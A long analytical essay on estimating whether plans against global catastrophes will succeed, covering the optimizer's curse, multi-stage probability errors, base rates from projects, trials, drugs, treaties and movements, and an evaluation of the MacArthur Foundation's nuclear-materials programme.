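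The curse is also weaker when the plans share errors. If all 20 plans rest on the same inflated estimate of pandemic risk, the mistake raises every score without favoring any of them. The foundation will still overestimate what its money achieves, but because of the shared estimate rather than because it chose the plan with the highest score.

*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the top-scoring plan may still be the best choice, even though its estimated value is inflated. Choosing it becomes a bad decision when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is accurate to within a coin. Nine others each contain 45 coins, but their labels may be off by as much as 19, and the highest shows 60. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins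 instead of about 50.

The correction pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls noisy estimates harder:

corrected estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 20 points on average and τ is 10. A speculative plan scores 60, and its σ is 20. The fraction in brackets is 100/500, so the plan keeps only a fifth of its 40-point lead over the average, and its corrected score is 28. A well-studied plan scores 40, and its σ is 5. It keeps four fifths of its 20-point lead, so its corrected score is 36, which makes it the better choice after correction.

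This removes the curse if the assumed average and spreads are right, but Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies shrinkage to experiments, where measured outcomes make these numbers easier to supply. Nobody has measured the true value of any plan against existential risk, so a funder has to guess both τ and σ. A rough correction is probably still better than none. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal applies the argument to people choosing among charities and causes. The argument should matter most for speculative causes that few people have researched, because estimates of their value have the most room for error.

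Selection can also favour deliberate exaggeration. In *Survival of the unfittest* (2009), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, argues that the projects that look best on paper get built, and that they often look best because their promoters have understated the costs and overstated the benefits. Buehler and colleagues accept that promoters may exaggerate to win approval, but they found similar optimism in students who had little to gain. Shrinkage corrects for exaggeration less reliably than for random error, because promoters who know that a funder will mark down their claims can claim more.

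### Can splitting a plan into steps make it look too unlikely?

Multiplying probabilities can also make people too pessimistic. Yudkowsky, who warned that detail makes forecasts seem plausible, argues in *The multiple stage fallacy* that splitting an event into enough stages can make it look improbable whether or not it is. In 2015, for example, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance less than 2%. Once Trump had passed the first four, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

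The multiplication rule itself is correct. The most important mistake is to use the wrong probabilities, by judging each stage as it looks today instead of as it would look if all the earlier ones had succeeded. Suppose a five-step plan depends on whether governments take its subject seriously, which is an even bet. If they do, each step has a 90% chance. If they don't, each has a 30% chance. Seen separately, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 8%. The plan's real chance is 30%:

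0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30

Someone who saw the first four steps succeed would be fairly sure that governments were taking the subject seriously, and should give the last step an 89% chance of success.

People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a true chance of 99%, but a cautious assessor never goes above 90% for any of them, the assessor will give the plan at most a 35% chance of success when its true chance is about 90%. Estimates are also too low when they count a step as necessary but the team could work around it. For example, if the trade association refuses to adopt the screening method, the biosecurity group could go directly to the largest companies.

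These are real mistakes, but one nomination is weak evidence that forecasters make them regularly, especially since Yudkowsky chose it after Trump had begun to win. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more careful version of the argument, calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that Silver's low figure might have been reasonable in advance. It argues that the more likely error was assigning 50% to each of the last two stages, since a Trump who had passed the first four would probably have been a stronger candidate. A proper test would collect many forecasts made by multiplying the probabilities of stages and check whether events given low probabilities happened more often than predicted.

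Both sides can be right, because they describe different ways of judging a plan. The forecasters in Istanbul judged a whole story at once and found it more convincing than they should have. Silver went wrong by judging each stage separately, without imagining that the earlier ones had succeeded. The arithmetic is most useful against a plan when every step is necessary and each step's probability already takes the earlier steps into account. Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest when one common cause affects several steps, or when the team has alternatives.

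### Plans with several routes

A plan can be much more likely to succeed if it has alternative routes to its goal. A route with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, has about a 35% chance of working. If a plan has three such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 73% (1 − 0.65³).

The 73% figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose again that success depends on whether governments are interested, which has a 50% chance, and that each route has a 65% chance of working if they are and a 5% chance if they aren't. Each route still has a 35% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 73% to 55%. If the routes always succeed or fail together, it is only 35%, and the second and third routes add nothing. A common cause therefore raises the chance that a whole chain of steps succeeds, because success at one step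 makes success at the next more likely, but lowers the chance that at least one of several alternatives works, because they tend to fail together.

Different routes to a goal can easily share a weakness without the planners noticing. Three projects with different methods may depend on the same funder or minister. They may also rest on the same mistaken idea of where the danger will come from, which is harder to spot because everyone involved believes it.

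*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how carelessly counting the routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated odds, the reverse of how carelessly counting stages can reduce them. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. An assessor who generously gives each route a 5% chance will arrive at 40%.

Preventing a catastrophe is harder when it could happen in several ways. Suppose an attacker could get a dangerous virus by ordering the DNA, making it on a laboratory machine or stealing a sample. If a plan has an independent 70% chance of blocking each route, it has only a 34% chance of blocking all three. Against a determined attacker, the plan needs to screen orders, control the machines and guard the samples, even though these may look like alternative ways to stay safe.

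## How often do comparable efforts achieve what they set out to do?

An assessor who distrusts both a plan's narrative and estimates made by multiplying probabilities can check how often similar efforts have worked. There is no list of prevented extinctions, but researchers have counted successes among construction projects, school programmes, new drugs and protest movements, and have measured the average effects of treaties. The success rates range from 0.5% to over 50%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers defined success.

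Reference class forecasting is the formal version of this check. It grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on planning errors, and Bent Flyvbjerg developed it into a procedure for construction projects. The forecaster measures how far the results of similar finished projects differed from their plans, then corrects the new plan by the same margins.

Suppose the biosecurity group expects companies to adopt its DNA screening within two years, and that of 20 earlier industry standards, half took more than 1.5 times as long as planned and four took more than 2.5 times as long. The group should then promise adoption within three years if it wants an even chance of keeping its promise, or five years if it wants an 80% chance. The forecaster sets this starting figure before looking at the new plan's details, so a vivid story is less likely to sway the estimate. But the method needs records of failures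 as well as successes, and somebody has to decide which past cases are similar enough.

### Large projects

The best-known collection of such records is Flyvbjerg's. It covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power stations, and goes back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner. About 48% of the projects met their budget. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner puts this at a little under half and says only about 8.5% met both budget and schedule. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to Flyvbjerg in Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations*.

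The success rate in the same database is therefore nearly one in two or one in 200, depending on how success is defined. Each added requirement lowers the rate, much as each necessary step lowers a plan's chance of success. About 18% of the projects that met their budget were also on time, and only about 6% of the projects that managed both also delivered the benefits.

That 6% is surprisingly low given other results from the same source. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes a sample of 2,062 public projects of eight types in 104 countries, which Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester analysed. ENR, a construction magazine, reports that they found benefit forecasts fairly accurate for bridges, buildings, power plants and roads. The large average shortfalls were in rail (34%) and bus rapid transit (58%). Forecasts for a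 type of project can be accurate on average even if most projects fall slightly short, because a few large surpluses can make up the difference. Flyvbjerg and Bester also warn that they had few benefit figures for most types, so the 0.5% may rest on far fewer than 16,000 projects.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the database is not open. Chapman, who reviews research on large projects, cites McLeod's 2023 complaint that Flyvbjerg's publications use what look like very similar databases without making the data available. The figures may still be right, but nobody else can recalculate them with a different definition of success, which would be the most useful check.

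A more basic criticism is that these figures don't show whether a project was worth building. *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* points out that the cost figures cover only construction, and that the benefit figures for transport projects are traffic volumes in the first year of operation. Suppose a city expects a $100 million bridge to bring $200 million in benefits. If the bridge costs 50% more than planned and brings 10% less benefit, it misses both targets, but the city has still spent $150 million to gain $180 million. The paper's simulations also show that errors as large as those Flyvbjerg found don't necessarily make society worse off. According to ENR, about 20% of projects, including Denmark's Great Belt bridge, beat their forecasts by enough to cover the extra cost.

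Whether a project meets its forecast also depends on how much its planners promised. A bridge project that missed its forecast would have counted as a success if the city had promised little enough. Existential-risk organisations could likewise improve their record by promising a report instead of a change in the law.

The failure rate also doesn't show how bad some failures were, so a planner who knew only how often computing projects go over budget would badly underestimate the money needed. In Flyvbjerg's data, about 18% of these projects went over budget by at least 50%, and those projects overran by 447% on average. Averaged over all computing projects, these overruns alone add about 80% to the planned cost (0.18 × 447%).

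### School programmes and nudges

Unlike construction records, randomised trials can show whether a programme made a difference. Some of the best evidence comes from education. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, commissioned 82 of them, and an American government body commissioned the other 59. Both require evaluators to publish every result, including disappointing ones.

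Trials found a statistically significant benefit in 23% of cases (29% in the United States and 18% in Britain). The average gain was 0.06 standard deviations. American pupils' reading improves by about 0.23 standard deviations between the fifth and sixth grades, so the average programme added about a quarter of a year's progress at that age.

The 23% includes only programmes whose trials found a benefit, and many trials were too small to detect a modest one. Even if every programme had raised scores by exactly 0.06 standard deviations, trials of these sizes would have detected the improvement only about 23% of the time. The results varied too much for all the programmes to have been equally effective, but many of those whose trials found no benefit may have helped a little.

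Lortie-Forgues and Inglis therefore also calculated how much more likely each trial's results were if the programme worked than if it did nothing. In 40% of the trials, the results were less than three times as likely under one possibility as under the other, so those trials were weak evidence either way. Another 38% favoured no effect, and 23% favoured a benefit. The foundation had committed over £110 million to evaluating 190 programmes, according to Nevill in its response to the paper, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*

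These programmes had also already been judged promising. Applicants to the British charity had to show evidence that their idea worked, and reviewers then chose among them. Untested ideas would probably do worse.

Earlier education research suggested much larger gains, averaging 0.40 standard deviations in one synthesis of more than 800 meta-analyses. Part of the difference comes from stricter methods in later studies, such as independent tests and comparison groups that receive some other form of teaching. Selective publication probably also explains part of it.

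A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a well-timed reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest American government nudge teams, which covered 23 million people. The journal trials raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the government trials.

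Someone who relied on journals would have expected nudges to have six times the effect that the government teams achieved. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of that gap and that differences in the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. Small samples made the selection problem worse, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect. As far as they knew, researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 government trials as academic papers.

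Nudges still worked on average, and at low cost, but the published record was skewed, as is likely in any field where organisations choose which results to publish. Existential-risk groups mostly write their own histories, and no outside funder requires them to publish every failure.

### Drug development

Much of the work on existential risk is research, and drug development has perhaps the best records of research that usually fails. Regulators define the stages of human testing, and a drug either wins approval or doesn't. The American trade association BIO, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), put the chance of a drug going from its first human trial to approval at 7.9%. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), Wong, Siah and Lo estimated it at 13.8%, using different data and another way of tracing drugs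 through the stages.

BIO's figure breaks down by stage:

| Stage | Share that moved on |
|---|---|
| First trials, mainly of safety | 52% |
| First real tests of whether the drug works | 29% |
| Large confirmatory trials | 58% |
| Regulator's decision | 91% |
| All four | 7.9% |

Only drugs that pass one stage enter the next, so each stage's success rate is the conditional probability a planner needs, and the rates can be multiplied. Most candidates fail when researchers first test whether the drug does what its inventors expected. By then, the drug has passed years of laboratory work, and researchers usually have a detailed account of how it should act in the body. Evidently, drugs can often fail in patients even when their mechanism seems well understood.

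These drug approval rates are biased in both directions. Companies abandon some drugs because the market looks too small, which lowers the rate without showing that the drugs failed medically. But approval requires evidence of benefit, not of a large benefit, and the rates exclude drugs that failed before human trials. A safety research programme that is still an idea is like a drug at that earlier stage, so 8% or 14% would be a generous comparison.

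### Treaties

Plans to reduce global dangers often aim for an international agreement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic review of whether such agreements work. The review covers 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, found among 24,096 records. Of these studies, 82 could be pooled, giving 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

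On average, trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. These are averages for each policy area, so they don't show what percentage of treaties worked.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the treaties mostly failed. Two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, write in their summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit. Treaties in the second group may have worked. The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence, and they are unrepresentative because they are the ones whose effects somebody had found a way to measure.

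To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted every result to a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A large study of a small effect can score higher than a small study of a large one, so the pooled figures reflect how much data each subject has as well as how much its treaties achieved.

Another difficulty is that countries choose which treaties to join. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If so, the treaty did not cause all of the apparent harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* describes conflicting research on the Convention Against Torture. One study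 found less torture among signatories a year after they signed, and another linked the treaty to more torture.

Even the success of trade agreements is open to dispute. In *"Big" Treaties, Small Effects*, Gowa and Hicks (2018) studied the tariff agreements that the United States made under a 1934 law. As the title suggests, they doubt that every landmark agreement raised trade by much.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested four design features: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement, meaning sanctions for members that break the rules. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement went with better results. This has become the study's main advice to negotiators, but very few treaties support it. Down To Earth gives the numbers:

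| Policy area | Treaties studied | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the only evidence that enforcement helps comes from two environmental treaties, which may have done better for some other reason. Nine trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties in those areas worked with or without them. Poirier and Hoffman still recommend enforcement for security treaties. They may be right, since countries have an obvious reason to cheat on a weapons agreement, but none of the security treaties in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the data can't be used to test the recommendation.

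Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. That may be because small groups already agree, or because large ones weaken the text until everyone can accept it. A treaty against a global danger usually has to include the countries that disagree most.

Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found much smaller effects from treaties when they measured from ratification than from signing, and none when they measured from the date the treaty came into force. Hoffman takes this to mean that treaties work mainly through the attention and social pressure around negotiations, but it could equally mean that governments sign when they are already about to change their policy.

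For arms control, there is some evidence on an earlier step, ratification. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used a database of 128 agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of signatories that never ratified. The gap was 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty and 27% for the Outer Space Treaty. They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and how many verification mechanisms an agreement had, whether it included procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether it had two parties or many.

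More elaborate agreements therefore seemed neither to deter countries nor to attract them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics matters more, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research, not on their data. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event, and some of its figures are out of date. In the more recent UN records they cite, the gap for the Arms Trade Treaty is about 17%. They could easily have missed a small effect of treaty design. If Hoffman is right that ratification adds little, a high ratification rate would also be poor evidence that a treaty works.

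Security treaties are also the hardest kind to evaluate by these methods, because a treaty that prevents a nuclear war protects members and non-members alike. Histories of single agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, can show more about how a treaty worked, but they don't provide a success rate.

### Protest movements and new laws

Some plans rely on public pressure. The best-known success rates for mass movements come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel a foreign power or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns fully achieved their goal 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%.

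Success has since become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, along with 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth suggests this is because recent movements have been smaller and have relied too much on street demonstrations, while governments have learned how to resist them. An organiser in 2010 who relied on the historical rate of 53% would have greatly overestimated the chance of success. Base rates can go out of date when opponents adapt, which is a particular concern for plans that depend on outwitting an attacker or persuading an industry with its own lobbyists.

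The 53% figure overstated the chances of success even in its own period, because it only included campaigns that attracted at least 1,000 people. Most attempts to start a mass movement presumably never get that far. To estimate its own chances, a new organisation with six staff would need the success rate of groups that started at that size, which nobody seems to have measured.

Campaigns for ordinary laws are a closer match to most existential-risk work, but few researchers have followed a full set of them from the start. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is a rough substitute, covering 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about. The government adopted a change within four years about 45% of the time when four in five well-off Americans favoured it, and about 18% of the time when only one in five did.

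These figures show how often policies pass, not how often advocates cause them to pass. Pollsters also ask mainly about proposals that are already prominent, so a campaign trying to get an obscure danger onto the agenda should expect worse odds. Even proposals with strong support among influential people passed within four years less than half the time.

### Choosing a reference class

| Past cases | What counted as success | Rate | Main reason for caution |
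|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects | Met the budget | 48% | Closed data |
| Large projects | Met budget, schedule and promised benefits | 0.5% | Few benefit figures |
| School programmes | Statistically significant benefit in a trial | 23% | Trials miss small benefits |
| Drugs entering human trials | Approval | 8–14% | Companies drop some for commercial reasons |
| Nonviolent mass campaigns, 1900–2006 | Full goal achieved | 53% | Omits movements that stayed small |
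| The same, 2010s | Full goal achieved | Under 34% | Same omission |
| Policies that most well-off Americans favoured | Adopted within four years | 45% | Omits obscure proposals |

Someone defending a plan could pick almost any number from this table, so the most important safeguard is to choose one that measures success by what the plan claims it will do. If the biosecurity group claims only that it will finish its paper on time and within budget, the 8.5% for large projects is the relevant kind of figure, though a paper is much easier to finish than a railway. If the group claims that it will lower the risk of a pandemic, it needs figures from cases in which somebody checked the final benefit. In this table, only the figures for school programmes and drugs qualify, since both rest largely on randomised trials.

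Forecasters also have to trade similarity against sample size. Five past campaigns for laboratory safety rules would resemble the DNA plan more closely than a thousand policies of every kind. But if two of the five succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A larger, looser class gives a more precise estimate, but one less relevant to the plan. Forecasters usually do best to try several classes, and to choose them before seeing which gives the result they want.

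Different steps in a plan can also have different reference classes. Suppose a plan needs a popular law to pass and then needs the law to have a measurable benefit. Multiplying 45% for the first step, from the policy data, by 23% for the second, from the school trials, gives about 10%. This estimate is rough, because school programmes are a crude guide to safety laws and the 23% partly reflects small trials. It is still a better starting figure than 45%, which covers only whether the law passes.

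The assessor can then adjust the base rate for the plan's particular features. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and the plan has a committed industry partner, as did 60% of the comparable projects that succeeded and 30% of those that failed. Out of 1,000 comparable projects, 100 succeeded and 900 failed, so 60 successes and 270 failures had a partner. The chance of success for a project with a partner is therefore 60 out of 330, or 18%.

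The calculation is shorter in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9, which is again 18%. A second feature of the same strength would raise the chance to 31%, but only if it added separate information. A committed partner and an experienced director may both be signs of a well-connected team, in which case the second adds little. To raise the chance from 10% to 50%, the evidence as a whole would have to be nine times as common among successes as among failures.

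Few features are likely to be that informative, and a detailed plan probably isn't one of them. In the earlier example, where capable teams wrote more detailed plans but the plans had no effect, 67% of successful teams and 57% of unsuccessful ones had a detailed plan. Detailed plans were therefore only 1.17 times as common among successful teams, so learning that a team had one would raise its estimated chance of success from 10% to 11.5%.

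All of these updates require data on failures. If a foundation finds that eight of its ten best grants had an industry partner, it can't tell whether partners help until it counts how many of its failed grants also had one.

### When a low success rate is acceptable

A field can do well with a low success rate if its rare successes are large enough. Suppose a foundation funds 100 projects at $2 million each. Ninety-five achieve nothing, and the other five are each worth $100 million. The foundation has turned $200 million into $500 million. Drug companies similarly rely on a few successful medicines to pay for all the others.

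The argument depends heavily on the success rate being 5%. At 1%, the same foundation would lose half its money. A foundation can't tell these rates apart from a short record. The chance that the first 20 projects all fail is 36% if the true rate is 5%, and 82% if it is 1%. Since 20 straight failures are only about 2.3 times as likely at the lower rate, an optimistic foundation could reasonably carry on after them. A 5% rate would look implausible only after about 60 straight failures, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening at that rate.

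A drug company learns which of its candidates worked, but people who hope for a rare, large reduction in existential risk may never know whether they achieved one, so they could keep funding failures indefinitely. To justify accepting a low success rate, they need evidence that some past efforts of the same kind had very large effects, taken from a list that includes all the failures. They also need intermediate results that help show whether current projects are on course for such an effect, such as a sharp drop in the number of companies willing to ship dangerous DNA.

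Funders who count on rare successes must also show that the failures are harmless. A failed drug trial can injure its volunteers, but regulators keep the drug away from everybody else. No regulator reviews a strategy paper or a campaign before it is published or launched. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, 94 do nothing, and five raise it by 0.03 points each. Together they raise the risk by 0.05 points, despite the one success.

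## What happened to earlier plans against nuclear weapons and other global dangers?

Success rates show how often plans of a given kind fail, but not which step fails. To find that step, an assessor needs a plan written out in detail beforehand and checked by outsiders afterwards. Few plans against global dangers meet both conditions. The fullest example is a programme on nuclear weapons that the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, ran from 2015. Governments have also tried to remove global dangers, from smallpox to biological weapons, and the results are usually clear even when the reasons for them are not.

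### The MacArthur Foundation's bet

By 2015, countries had cut their nuclear weapons from about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to fewer than 16,000. They had not made similar cuts in highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible, and the remaining stocks were enough for tens of thousands more weapons. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation's nuclear programme therefore aimed to eliminate these stocks. The programme was one of the foundation's "Big Bets", time-limited attempts at major change.

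Between October 2014 and June 2020, the programme made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. It expected policy research, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, and training to give officials credible proposals and keep governments in contact. By 2025, this would help to stabilise the nuclear order, meaning the treaties, institutions and habits of restraint that govern nuclear weapons. A stable order would allow governments to negotiate an agreement by 2030 to end production of the materials and eliminate the stocks.

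MacArthur hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to check this chain. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews, surveys, the public statements and bills of members of Congress, and estimates of nuclear stocks. The researchers had no comparison group, and they warn that the effect of particular grants was hard to isolate.

| Link in the plan | What the evaluators found by mid-2020 |
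|---|---|
| Grants produce credible proposals and keep talks going | Good evidence |
| Proposals and talks make officials better informed | Good evidence, but mostly for mid-level officials and a few members of Congress |
| Informed officials change national policy | A few modest cases |
| These gains help to stabilise the nuclear order by 2025 | Little evidence, and the order had weakened |
| A stable order allows an agreement by 2030 | Efforts to start negotiations had stalled |
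| The agreement eliminates the stocks | Stocks had barely changed, and the grants had no visible effect on them |

The early steps in the plan worked well. Officials confirmed that they used the grantees' advice, and grantees kept former American and Russian officials talking when their governments were not. But much of this work only slowed a decline. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, grantees worked to keep European governments committed to it.

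The programme also paid for 18 fellowships in Congress. In the Congress then sitting, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate. The fellowships may not have caused this, because senators who already care about nuclear weapons are more likely to want a fellow. Gienapp and colleagues raise the same doubt about resolutions in the House of Representatives. Greater awareness did not always help either. The number of members who regularly discussed nuclear issues online rose from 17 to 27 between 2016 and 2019, but most of them took positions that did not support the treaties and norms the programme was defending.

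The clearest policy success was in South Carolina, where the government was building a plant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that the plant was dangerous and that there were better ways to dispose of the plutonium. The government closed the project in 2018, and officials confirmed that outside experts had shaped the debate. However, the projected cost had already risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, so the government might have closed the project anyway. Congress later provided money to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site.

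Grantees also helped persuade Congress to fund research on submarine fuel that can't be used in weapons, at $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. Japan's atomic energy commission adopted some of one grantee's recommendations on reducing the country's plutonium. In Finland, a grantee worked with the regulator on tamper-proof records for buried nuclear waste. These are real intermediate outcomes, but the evaluators could not see how they would lead to a global agreement.

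The evaluators judged the stability of the nuclear order by four measures. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons and the number of weapons worldwide had not risen significantly, but the evaluators could not connect either fact to the grants. The other two measures had worsened. The United States had abandoned several agreements, including a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, and leaders' statements suggested that they considered the order unstable.

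The final goal was even further away. The estimated world stock of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, mainly because the United States and Russia disposed of uranium their militaries no longer needed, but each figure has a margin of error of at least 125 tonnes. The plutonium stock grew from 505 to 520 tonnes. Gienapp and colleagues concluded there was no "clear line of sight" to the 2025 goal unless both the political situation and the strategy changed, and they saw no path to the 2030 agreement either.

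### The foundation leaves

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear work and told its grantees in February 2021. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, explain in *hard choices and inspiring creativity* that the evaluators could not see how to reach the goals in time. The director of the Arms Control Association, one of the grantees, found the decision puzzling and asks in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the foundation did not change its goal and move the money to nuclear work with better prospects. The evaluators had suggested ways to improve the strategy, such as adding public campaigns and coordinating the grantees better.

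The foundation spent another $30 million on closing grants, with less emphasis on particular policy outcomes and more on strengthening the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) rates four groups of these grants:

| Aim of the closing grants | Amount | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5m | Mixed progress |
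| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3m | Some progress |
| Limit the dangers of expanding nuclear power | $3.1m | Some progress |
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8m | Good progress |

Grants that helped organisations prepare for the loss of MacArthur's money received the highest rating. But fewer than half of the ten grantees had found any replacement funding, and most worried about whether they could carry on as before. The ratings can't show that the closing grants worked better than the Big Bet, because the foundation had chosen goals for the closing grants that grantees had much more control over.

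MacArthur's later account of the Big Bet is more flattering than the evaluation. The foundation writes in *Nuclear Challenges* that the 2020 evaluators found a significant impact "towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". The evaluators reported progress on short-term outcomes and a few national policies, but they did not measure the risk and found no effect on world stocks.

### What became of the 2025 and 2030 targets

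The nuclear order was unstable by the end of 2025. Dawn's *Global nuclear arms control to stay under pressure in 2026* quotes a Russian specialist who thought the dismantling of arms control was almost complete. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons under it, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Six months after it expired, they had not agreed on a replacement. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

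The total number of nuclear weapons nevertheless fell. *World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts it at about 12,187 at the start of 2026. That is roughly a quarter below the 2015 figure, largely because the United States and Russia are still dismantling warheads they retired long ago. SIPRI also found that states were relying more on nuclear weapons as instruments of power (SIPRI 2026). If we judged a plan by the total alone, it would look successful even though the order it was meant to protect was breaking down.

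The 2030 agreement is still possible in principle, but governments are moving away from it. In May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to agree on the outcome of a review conference for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that successive drafts dropped or weakened passages on halting production of weapons material and on dismantling or converting the plants that make it, but members still could not agree. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to the war in Iran and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. The next conference is in 2031.

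In a more hopeful report from Russian state media, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Blinova (2026) writes that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but this shared principle does not limit weapons or materials.

### Why the targets were out of reach

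Politics was clearly a large part of the problem, but a more sympathetic American president was not enough to solve it. MacArthur had planned during the Obama presidency, when a series of summits was persuading countries to give up nuclear material. Donald Trump then became president and withdrew from several agreements. MacArthur had allowed for some of this in choosing the 2025 date, assuming that a president who supported the nuclear order might take office after the 2020 election and would need a full term. Joe Biden did win, and he and Vladimir Putin promptly extended New START for five years. But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty in 2023.

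The theory of change also had faults that did not depend on who was president. Grantees could reach officials but seldom the leaders who make the major nuclear decisions. The foundation put no money into building public pressure, and it spread its grants over so many subjects that the evaluators sometimes couldn't see how they fit together. Many grantees barely knew what the strategy was when they received their grants. The foundation also didn't specify in its plan how stable the nuclear order would have to be before an agreement became possible. When political conditions became unfavourable to the programme in 2017, the foundation put more money into protecting the nuclear order but kept the same methods and expected outcomes.

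These two explanations are compatible. Grantees did best when a government was already deciding something. For example, the South Carolina plant closed under Trump because its cost had made people in both the government and Congress willing to drop it. Without such an opening, even excellent research changed little. The plan could inform officials, but nothing MacArthur was paying for could reliably make governments willing to act. Under more favorable conditions, this weakness might have gone unnoticed for longer.

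A longer timetable might not have saved the plan, though ten to fifteen years was ambitious and some people blame it for the failure. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and formal negotiations have yet to begin. More time would have given grantees more opportunities to use, but the opportunities would not have come more often. Blaming the timetable is also too easy, because any failed plan might have worked eventually.

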